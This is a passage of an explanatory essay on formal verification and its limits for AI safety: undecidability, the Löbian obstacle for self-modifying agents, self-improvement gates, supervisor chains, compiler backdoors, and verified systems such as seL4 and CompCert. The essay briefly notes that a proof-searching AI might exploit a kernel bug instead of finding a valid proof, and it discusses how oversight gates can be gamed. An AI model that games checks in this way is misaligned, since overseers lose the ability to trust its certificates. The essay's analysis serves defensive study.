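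*Transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models, are even harder to verify. One set of problems in the competition uses two transformers, which its proposers cut down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make verification easier. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Another set includes larger transformers that generate images, but each network in that set takes only five numbers as input.

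Most of the specifications are also narrow. A typical one requires that no small change to a particular picture alters the label the network gives it. In one set of problems, which includes medical questions to chatbots, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier checks that the small network puts every list within certain ranges into the right class, but the proof does not cover the language model.

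Eight of the thirteen verifiers in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A newcomer with a bug in its reporting had 955 such answers, and the winner had one. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a proof whenever a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, so that a separate checker could confirm the result.

Rounding is another reason a proof may not hold on a real machine. Many verifiers model networks as calculating with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. A network can therefore satisfy its specification in exact arithmetic and narrowly break it on a real machine, just as the counter that goes up in threes is safe in ordinary arithmetic and unsafe in eight bits. The organisers run every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment. They classify separately those that break the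 specification only within a margin of 0.0001, because another computer might give a different result.

The networks in the competition take inputs of a fixed size, whereas a language model takes texts of different lengths. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a transformer encoder, a network that reads a whole text and produces a verdict on it, accepts any input. This question is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually analyse. The difficulty comes from the unlimited number of possible texts, as in Rice's result for programs that always stop. If the encoder rounds its numbers to a fixed width, as real hardware does, the question becomes decidable. In some of these cases, however, it is NEXPTIME-hard, which means that the worst-case time grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Unlike the coNP result,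 this one does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

*Recurrent* networks, which feed part of their output back into themselves at every step, show the same contrast. If they compute with exact numbers of unlimited length, they can simulate any Turing machine, because the digits of a number can serve as the machine's tape. Most questions about their behaviour over time are then undecidable. With a fixed number of bits, a recurrent network has finitely many configurations, so the argument about repeated configurations applies.

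Real language models also limit the length of their input, so the number of possible inputs is finite but enormous. A model that accepts up to 1,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4699 possible full-length inputs, far more than the number of configurations of a program with a kilobyte of memory.

### All finite machines at once

Gumbau Mezquita argues that, even in principle, a civilization could not certify all its software safe by using only finite machines. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A *finite structure* is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the connections between them.

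The proof uses the halting problem. For any machine M, one can write a statement that describes a complete run of M as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. The statement requires that the first row show the starting position, each later row follow from the one before by M's rules, and M stop in some row. Such a finite grid exists exactly when M stops, so the opposite statement, that no such grid exists, is true in all finite structures exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that listed every statement true in all finite structures would confirm every case in which a machine runs forever, and no algorithm can do that.

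Gumbau Mezquita argues against a proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI to systems that always stop. He grants that an exhaustive search can decide whether a given finite structure is safe. But he objects that a safety guarantee must hold across all possible hardware configurations, and by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can decide that in general.

"All finite structures" includes structures of every size, so the theorem again allows the unlimited memory that the restriction to finite machines was meant to rule out. A civilization needs a guarantee for the machines it will build. If it fixes a maximum size, only finitely many structures remain, and an exhaustive search can in principle check them all. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that modifies itself may produce configurations that nobody listed in advance. That is a reason to control what the system may become, but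 questions about a machine of limited size remain decidable.

Even without a maximum size, the theorem rules out only a general method. For some programs, a single proof covers every size. The counter that goes up in twos never reaches 7, however many bits it has, because wrapping around never turns an even number into an odd one.

Gumbau Mezquita's other argument concerns the difficulty of checking a single structure. He shows that for some specifications the problem is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with modest memory. He concludes that these specifications cannot be verified faster than exponential time if P ≠ PSPACE. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and some running times fall between polynomial and exponential. He also accepts that many specifications may be easy to check, because worst-case hardness does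 not make every specification hard.

He derives a trilemma from these results: no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all the specifications he considers. The engineers can keep soundness and speed by giving up completeness, for example by using a verifier that approves only programs with short certificates.

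## Checking the checker and its successors

If the engineers run only programs that come with certificates, the safety of everything they run depends on the program that checks the certificates, which can also contain mistakes. The engineers will eventually want to replace this checker with a faster one, or let an AI system write the replacement, and they will want a certificate for the new checker too. Two theorems of logic limit what such a certificate can establish.

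### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent theory of ZFC's kind can prove its own consistency, which prevents ZFC from certifying the program that searches it for a contradiction. The program that Pérez-Acle built against verifiers leads to a short proof of the theorem. Let T be such a theory, and let q be the version of that program that searches T for a proof that q is safe.

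Suppose q did open the vault. Then T proves that q never opens it. But q opened it after finitely many steps, and T can prove the outcome of any finite run step by step, so T also proves that q opens the vault and is therefore inconsistent. So if T is consistent, q is safe.

This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, q is safe". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that q is safe. Then q would find that proof and open the vault, and T would be inconsistent.

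Löb's theorem (1955) extends this to other statements. Anyone who relies on T accepts, for every statement A, that if T proves A, then A is true. Löb showed that T can prove this claim about A only if T already proves A. Suppose T proves the claim, and add "A is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove A. But if T does not prove A, adding "A is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so "A is false" contradicts T, and T proves A. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can establish its own reliability only on questions it can already answer.

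### Why a machine cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to machines that build other machines in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent *tiles* if its rules allow it to build another agent with the same rules and similar goals, which can then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose the laboratory's controller may act only after proving in T that the action is safe. It designs a successor that plans better and follows the same rule. Building the successor is an action, so the controller must first prove in T that the successor will act safely. It can easily prove that the successor takes an action only if T proves the action safe. It must then get from "T proves the action safe" to "the action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves that this step is valid only for actions it already proves safe.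 The controller could check the successor's actions one by one, but the successor is meant to handle situations that the controller has not worked through.

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a smaller case. A machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in T and reports what it finds. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine learns that T proves A but cannot infer A from that. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed. In another of Weaver's cases, the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is too long for anyone to write out, so the machine can never act on A.

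The controller has this problem because its rule accepts only proofs in T. The engineers have grounds outside T for relying on T, so they do not have the problem.

### Ways around the obstacle

One remedy is for each successor to use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "T₀ is consistent", T₂ be T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent", and so on. T₁ proves that every program certified in T₀ keeps the vault shut, because if a certified program opened the vault, T₀ would prove both that it does and that it does not. A controller that uses T₁ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₀. A controller that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a line of 100 successors, but the last one uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor that also uses T₀.

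The engineers can also do the checking in a stronger theory. They keep every controller at T₀ and prove in T₁ that each new one is safe. They need T₂ only if they hand their own job to a machine and then want to certify that machine's replacement. Under this arrangement, Löb's theorem limits how many layers of checking a civilization can automate, but not how often it can replace the software in the bottom layer.

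A third option is for the successor to attach a proof in T to every action, and for a fixed checker to verify the proof before the action goes ahead. Nobody has to prove anything about the successor itself, but the checker can never change, and every action needs a proof short enough to write out.

Weaver considers changing the controller's rule so that a proof of "T proves A" permits whatever A permits. This deals with the assistant and with the proof that is too long to write, but not with claims about infinitely many situations. The controller may be able to prove "for every n, T proves that the action in situation n is safe" but not "for every n, the action in situation n is safe". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory could always infer the second kind of statement from the first, and Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can. Let A(n) say that text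 number n is not a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T can prove that every A(n) has a proof in T. If text n is not a proof of 0 = 1, a finite check shows this. If it is, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then infer "for every n, A(n)", it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

Weaver's solution adds the term *assertible*, which means roughly that a perfect justification exists. His extended theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and it is consistent if the original axioms are true statements of arithmetic. It avoids Löb's theorem because it has no rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". The designers would have to allow the controller to act on assertible claims, and their reasons for doing so would again come from outside the theory.

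Later work found more cases in which agents can approve their equals, or "tile". *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports that some proof-based agents can tile if they can prove a few basic properties of their environment, and shows that causal graphs with a certain structure qualify. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief behind most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, and offers two logics that avoid it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the problem only partly solved, especially for agents that act on probabilities. Today's AI systems do not wait for proofs before acting, so the obstacle matters mainly for the certified succession that a very cautious civilization would want.

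### Systems that modify themselves

In his second theorem, Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by a computable rule Φ that takes a program and returns its next version. Suppose Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and leaves the safety status of the program that does nothing unchanged. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

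He concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can tell us whether the next one will be. This does not follow. In his example, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, and Φ makes it answer only input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so if we know the current version is safe, an algorithm can correctly answer that the next one will be unsafe. The undecidable part is whether the current version is safe.

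The conclusion is true for a different Φ. Let Φ(x) be a program that runs x on input 0 without access to the vault, reads the output as a description of a machine M and an input w, simulates M on w, and opens the vault if M halts. A program x that only returns such a description is safe. Its next version, Φ(x), is safe exactly when M runs forever on w, and no algorithm can decide that for every M and w.

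So nobody can predict the results of arbitrary self-modification, even if the first version is certified. But the engineers can choose the rule for modification, just as they can choose which programs to run. They can let the system propose any modification, along with a certificate that the new version meets the specification. A fixed checker installs the new version if the certificate is valid and otherwise keeps the old one. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe. This rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem does not apply to it.

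The vault gate is a counterexample to another claim by Gumbau Mezquita, that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. If modifications can change everything except the gate, the system can learn new tasks forever, and a single proof covers every version.

He does discuss updates that carry proofs. He objects that the system loses legitimate changes whose proofs are too long, and that it must stop during each check, because a new version that started work before the check finished would run uncertified. Both are real drawbacks, but neither makes the system unsafe.

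*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a more ambitious gate, which should accept an update exactly when the new version is better than the old. No gate that always reaches a verdict can do this. The proof again uses a candidate that runs the gate on itself and then behaves so that the verdict is wrong. Hiding the gate's code makes such a candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. A system that sees which of its proposals the gate accepts can also gradually learn to predict the gate's verdicts.

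A gate that accepts only updates with valid proofs of improvement is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it rejects infinitely many real improvements. Proving that the new version is better may require proving that the old one never finishes its task, and no method can confirm every such case. Moser and colleagues trace the design to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites its own code only after it finds a proof that the change will raise its expected utility, a numerical measure of how well it achieves its goals.

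Gates that rely on tests can fail even without an adversary. In an example from Moser and colleagues, the gate counts how many tasks a program solves within a time limit. Suppose the first version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to score, and each update makes the program solve one more task quickly but fail another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate measured the score correctly every time. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The vault rule does not have this weakness, because each certificate covers the rule itself and not a timed substitute for it.

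Statistical gates also accumulate errors. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires the gate's chances of accepting a dangerous modification to have a finite sum over all modifications, and its chances of accepting a good one to have an infinite sum. If the gate accepted one in a thousand dangerous proposals and such proposals kept coming, it would eventually let one through. It must therefore become stricter over time, but if its evidence is imperfect, it then also rejects more improvements. The paper proves that the two requirements can conflict, and also gives constructions that satisfy both. A sound proof checker meets the first requirement because it never accepts a modification that breaks the specification.

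A gate controls which modifications go ahead, but not which ones the system proposes. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016), the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current goals. An agent that meets this condition would also preserve harmful goals, so the condition protects people only if the goals were good to begin with.

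### Supervisors of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if no simple program can judge an advanced AI, adding a second AI to judge it and a third to judge the second does not help. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some violations. A supervisor strong enough to catch them all must itself be a general, self-modifying AI, and nobody can certify that it will remain reliable. A finite chain of supervisors therefore ends with an uncertified system, and an infinite chain has no level at which certification succeeds. He directs the argument at *scalable oversight*, research on how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

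His proof that weak supervisors fail applies only to supervisors that observe a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. For each such supervisor, he constructs a series of unsafe versions of the system that pass because they behave correctly on the observed inputs and incorrectly on all others. But a proof checker reads the program's text and a proof about it, and a short proof, such as the one that a counter stays even, can cover every step the program takes. The checker can follow such a proof even if it can do nothing else the program does, and it never needs to modify itself. A small fixed program that people can read could therefore be at the top of the tower.

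A weak verifier can sometimes check a claim without reading a full proof. In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson (2021) proposes that each generation of AI question the next, more powerful one in a way that exposes false claims. For example, suppose a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that one wallet is red and another is green. The verifier holds the wallets behind her back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them and asks the prover which is which. A prover who cannot tell them apart is right half the time, so the chance of passing k rounds by luck is 2^−k, which is less than 1 in 10^30 for 100 rounds.

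In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that protocols of this kind exist for every question a computer can settle with modest memory. One such question is whether a machine with limited memory will ever open the vault. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that the safety of AI agents with bounded context, values and running time is among the hardest questions in this class. A weak verifier could therefore check a powerful system's claim about such an agent, but the powerful system would first have to find the answer, and nobody knows a method that is always fast. Carlson adds that each safety property needs a mathematical form that suits such a protocol. The vault rule can be put in such a form, but nobody has found one for "shares human values".

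Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, like the two modules that each obeyed a dose limit. If the vault has two locks, two programs that can each turn one key can open it together. The engineers therefore need a certificate for the whole tower, even if they have certified every level separately.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument is more convincing where nobody can write a specification, as with medical advice, because a small proof checker then has nothing to check. If engineers can evaluate the advice only with another trained model, they have to ask how far they can rely on that model, and adding a third model raises the same question.

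### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that, under their definitions, no AI system can be safe, trusted and general at once. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe, whatever their reasons. It is *general* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

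In the simplest version of the proof, a system A judges whether programs always stop. A program G, built like the one in the halting proof, loops forever if A answers that G always stops, and otherwise stops. A safe system cannot give that answer, because it would be false, so G stops. Anyone who assumes A is safe can therefore prove that G always stops, but A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan obtain similar results for planning and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. For some networks, a safe system needs about as many steps as the network has points, while people who trust the system have a short proof that no path exists. The conflict remains even if A gives probabilities that may be wrong by up to 0.25.

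Like A, the human cannot prove that G stops without assuming that A is safe. If the engineers gave A this assumption as an axiom, A could prove that G stops. But if A then said so, G would loop forever, making A's claim false. A second machine that assumes A is safe can solve the problem as easily as a human can. The theorem therefore distinguishes a system from any outsider, human or machine, that assumes the system is safe.

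People face the same limit. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop, loops forever if she says yes, and stops if she says anything else. Alice cannot truthfully say yes. Colleagues who know that she never makes false claims can prove that the program will stop.

The other definitions are also strict. A system is not general if it misses a single problem that a human can solve, even one about the system itself. "Safe" covers only what a system claims, so a system that opened the vault without saying anything false would count as safe. Panigrahy and Sharan say their result does not rule out safe, trusted and general systems under looser definitions that may be good enough in practice. They also point out that training a system to handle its own G does not solve the problem, for the same reason that adding missed programs to a verifier does not.

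### Small checkers and the tools beneath them

Proof software, like proof-carrying code, usually separates building a proof from checking it. A small part called the *kernel* checks every step. A bug elsewhere may prevent the software from finding a proof, but it should not let a false theorem through. The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant by John Harrison, has only a few hundred lines, so one person can read all of it. More elaborate systems need larger kernels. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that, on average, one critical bug had been found each year in Coq, since renamed Rocq.

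Independent re-checking guards against such bugs. Lean, for example, can export a finished proof to a file that separately written checkers can read, so a false proof has to get past all of them. This matters more when an AI system searches for proofs, because a system trained to get proofs accepted may exploit a bug in the kernel instead of finding a valid proof. Using several checkers does not protect against a mistake they all share, which can happen if their developers misread the same rule.

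Engineers can also prove a checker correct, but Gödel's theorem limits what they can prove. In 2006, Harrison used HOL Light to prove that its own logic, minus one axiom, is consistent. To prove the complete logic consistent, he had to add a stronger axiom. Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for the core of Coq and proved it correct in Coq, but they had to assume a property of Coq's theory that implies its consistency.

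Jared Davis's proof assistant Milawa (2009) shows that a chain of successors can work in practice. It starts with a simple checker and moves to more powerful ones in stages. Before each change, the current checker verifies a proof that the new one accepts only statements that the original rules could also prove. Löb's theorem does not block this, because the proof concerns what is provable, not what is true. A rule that Davis built in from the start then allows the switch. This rule resembles Weaver's proposal to let "T proves A" permit whatever A permits. The later checkers save much time, but they cannot prove anything that the first could not.

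Before even a correct checker can run, a *compiler* must translate its source code into instructions for the processor. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler can undermine everything it translates. His compiler recognised the program that checks passwords at login and added a secret password to it. It also recognised its own source code and added both tricks to any new compiler it produced, so they survived even after Thompson deleted them from the source code. An attacker could do the same to the laboratory's checker, and the engineers could read every line of source code for the checker and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

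David Wheeler developed a defence called *diverse double-compiling*, which uses a second compiler from an independent source. Suppose engineers suspect compiler A, and have its source code and an unrelated compiler B.

1. They translate A's source code with B. The result, X, contains different instructions from A but should behave as the source code describes.
2. They translate A's source code again, this time with X, and call the result Y.
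3. They compare Y with A.

If A is a faithful translation of its own source code, Y and A should be identical bit for bit, as long as the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. If A contains Thompson's trick, they will differ unless B contains a matching trick. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, with an Intel compiler as the second. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so engineers still have to read that code for ordinary mistakes.

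After all these checks, the engineers still rely on a theory that they cannot prove consistent without assuming something stronger. If that theory is ZFC, their main evidence is that mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction. They also rely on a short checker that people have read, at least one compiler without a matching trick, the processor, and the wording of the specification. This list stays the same whether the checker serves ten programs or a million, but a single mistake in the checker could affect every approval. If the engineers find a mistake, they can correct the checker and rerun it on every certificate they have kept. That will identify the programs they should not have approved, but it cannot undo what those programs have already done.

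## What verified software has achieved and where it has failed

Since 2009 several groups have built software with machine-checked proofs, and others have tried to break it. Engineers must still trust some things, from the proof checker to the wording of the specification, and the results show which of these fail in practice.

### An operating-system kernel with a complete proof

An operating-system kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can defeat every safeguard in the programs that run on top. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4, a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, does only what its specification allows.

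The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states the effect of every request a program can make, but not how the kernel carries it out. A more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code. The team proved that the code can do only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one allows.

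If the proof's assumptions hold, the seL4 kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request, whatever programs run on it, even malicious ones. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it always returns an answer, but Klein and colleagues proved that this kernel returns an answer to every request.

Most of the work went into finding and proving more than 150 invariants. For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must ensure that no references to the old contents remain. Searching all of memory each time would be slow, so the kernel tests a single pointer, and a chain of invariants shows that this test is enough.

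The seL4 proof has 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 on work specific to seL4 and 9 on tools and methods other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already exposed 16 faults in the C code, and the proof exposed 144 more. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places nobody had updated after a change, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

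Klein and colleagues also designed the kernel so that they could prove it correct. It runs on one processor, keeps interrupts mostly switched off, and leaves the software that controls devices outside the kernel. They changed the C code in 54 places only to make the proof easier. Later changes took more work to prove than to program. One small new feature took a day to design and write, and just under a week to prove. A set of larger features took several months to write and 1.5 to 2 person-years to prove.

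The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and it left out 1,200 lines of startup code. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* reports that the group has since extended the proof to the compiled code, security properties, system initialisation and more types of processor. According to the blog microkerneldude, the proof about compiled code removes the risk from a faulty or compromised compiler, such as Thompson's.

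### A compiler that testers could not break

Ordinary compilers contain many bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) described Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled programs. Any disagreement meant at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

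The compiler CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. The proof did not cover the front end, which prepares the source text for the later stages, and Yang and colleagues found six bugs there. In one case, a program compared −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1. The front end treated both numbers as unsigned, which turned −1 into a huge positive number, so the program gave the wrong answer.

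Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field for a distance in memory, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert generated an instruction with a distance of 44,432, which does not fit. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected it, so no faulty program resulted.

CompCert's developers responded by extending the proof to part of the front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the compiler and could not find a mistranslation in the version under development in early 2011. The test programs, which were generated by Csmith, contained no floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, but they exposed bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler tested. These stages rewrite programs to make them faster, and the tests found no bugs in CompCert's.

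### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes and found 16. In a distributed system, several computers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol, which is easy to get wrong, to keep the copies consistent when machines crash. The table shows where the bugs were. The "connecting code" links the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system.

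| System | Lines | Connecting code | Specification | Verification tools | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol errors and found none, although mature unverified systems have many. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no bugs in its connecting code.

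The bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the environment it ran in. Chapar's algorithm needs a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the program sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate could replace a new value with an old one. Verdi's server was written to receive each request in one piece and crashed when only part had arrived. Nine of the 11 bugs in this group made servers crash or hang.

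One crash happened in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified program. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests called itself so many times that it ran out of memory. The proof did not account for memory use, so its guarantee did not hold on the real machine.

The specification bug in IronFleet concerned repeated requests. If a payment order arrives twice, for example, the system should carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this rule. The proof could not settle the disagreement, because the dispute was about what users should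 be able to expect. In Chapar, a check tested the wrong variable and therefore always succeeded.

The faults in IronFleet's tools were more dangerous because they could approve any program. The tool that ran the verifier read only the first part of the verifier's report, missed a later line stating that the prover had crashed, and reported success even for a program that asserted something false. IronFleet's distributed package also contained incompatible files that made the prover crash. Because of a separate fault, interrupting the verifier also produced a report of success. Requiring a certificate and checking it separately would have prevented these false approvals, because a crashed or interrupted prover leaves no finished proof.

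Engineers can look for specification errors by deliberately damaging a program and rerunning the verifier. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may lack a rule. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code. For three IronFleet functions, it needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to switch off the protection against repeats while still passing verification. Bugrara recommends the same test for Ethereum programs.

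Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are too few to give reliable proportions. Fonseca and colleagues also left the operating system, the hardware and the core of each verifier out of the study, so their results are not evidence that those parts are sound. De Moura (2026), for instance, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's developers had to repair faults in its proof-checking kernel in August 2026.

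### Proofs written by AI

The seL4 team spent about ten hours on proof for every hour of design and programming. AI systems have since sharply reduced that work, at least for small programs. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an experiment with part of a decompressor for Zstandard, a widely used compression format. That part builds a table from a list of probabilities. The format's official description supplies three sample tables for testing, but the goal was to prove that every table has the right size and structure, whatever the probabilities. Several language models could produce a proof in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to rewrite some of the program to make the proof easier, and the finished decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard one. In July 2026, the author's attempts to have models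 prove fast, hand-optimised machine code equivalent to the version written in Lean worked only for tiny functions.

By October, AI systems were proving properties of ordinary compiled software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source code. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, more than seven times the length of the seL4 proof. But they cover only security properties, while the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does.

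Proofs about compiled code used to be too laborious for people to write, and Bugrara called the work prohibitively tedious in 2019. In October 2026, Leip presented a proof in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that covers everything a Linux process does while it runs one complete program, including the standard library built into the program. AI models wrote the proof under expert guidance. It applies to the x86 processors found in most servers and personal computers, which are harder to model than simpler designs.

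AI-written proofs leave the same kinds of gaps as human ones. Between February and April 2026, Claude wrote a version of the compression library zlib and proved it correct, in about 660 sessions directed by the Lean developer Kim Morrison. The main theorem, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), is that compressing and then decompressing any input below one gigabyte returns the original data. A library that only copied its input would also satisfy this theorem, so other theorems must show that the program follows the compression format.

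*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then asked a Claude agent to attack it. The agent ran 105 million tests on damaged and random files in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the library's own code.

It did find two other bugs. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which had no proofs and used the file size listed in an archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

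The other bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To reserve memory for n bytes, the runtime added 24 to n. If n was close to 2^64, the sum wrapped around to a small number, as the eight-bit counter does. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes but let the program write far more. Every proof about a Lean program had assumed that this code worked.

For certain inputs, the logical definition of one of Lean's text functions returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole original text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) combined the two results into a contradiction and used it to write a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long, which Lean accepted. The kernel was not at fault. The proof used an option that trusts the compiler, and Lean's list of the proof's axioms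 showed this. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proofs in mathematics have no program to verify, which leaves the question of whether the formal statement matches what people mean by it. OpenAI's models produced 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 38 of those Lean files do not state the paper's main theorem. Some prove only an intermediate result, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. But a reader who saw only that a paper had a Lean proof could wrongly conclude that its main theorem had been checked.

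Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than the intended one is worse, because the proof succeeds, as it did for Karazoupis's altered version of Goldbach's conjecture.

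Longer statements are harder to check by eye. Lean's main library lacks some of the concepts needed for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so one formal statement of it relies on more than 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem states, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of them. Xena thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. This is reasonable for a complete classification, since an error in one of the listed groups would probably make the theorem false. A successful proof would be poor evidence that a safety rule is right, because it is easier to prove that software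 follows a rule that forbids too little.

The same problem arises for software that nobody designed to be verified. CPython, which runs almost all Python code, has hundreds of thousands of lines of C, and Python has no precise written definition apart from what CPython does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean, test each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove theorems about the copies. The agents wrote 613,318 lines, and by November 2026 a second agent had accepted the work on 4,071 functions, or 16% of the code that needed checking. The project also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory. The proofs apply to the copies, and the tests are the only evidence that the copies match the C code.

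### Theory, labour and specification

These bugs all came from a missing rule, code without a proof, a wrong description of the machine or a faulty tool, not from the undecidability of program safety. Even a perfect algorithm for checking programs against their specifications would have accepted IronFleet with its protection switched off, because the altered program met the specification.

Undecidability played an indirect part. Developers leave the edges of a system unverified partly because proofs take work, and Bugrara attributes some of that work to Rice's theorem. But the amount of work needed has fallen steeply since 2009, so the theorem does not determine it.

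Published projects may also give too favourable a picture, because teams rarely write about programs they failed to verify. In the projects that succeeded, people or AI models rewrote code that was hard to prove correct. Rice's theorem does not rule out this method, which works only if someone is allowed to change the program.

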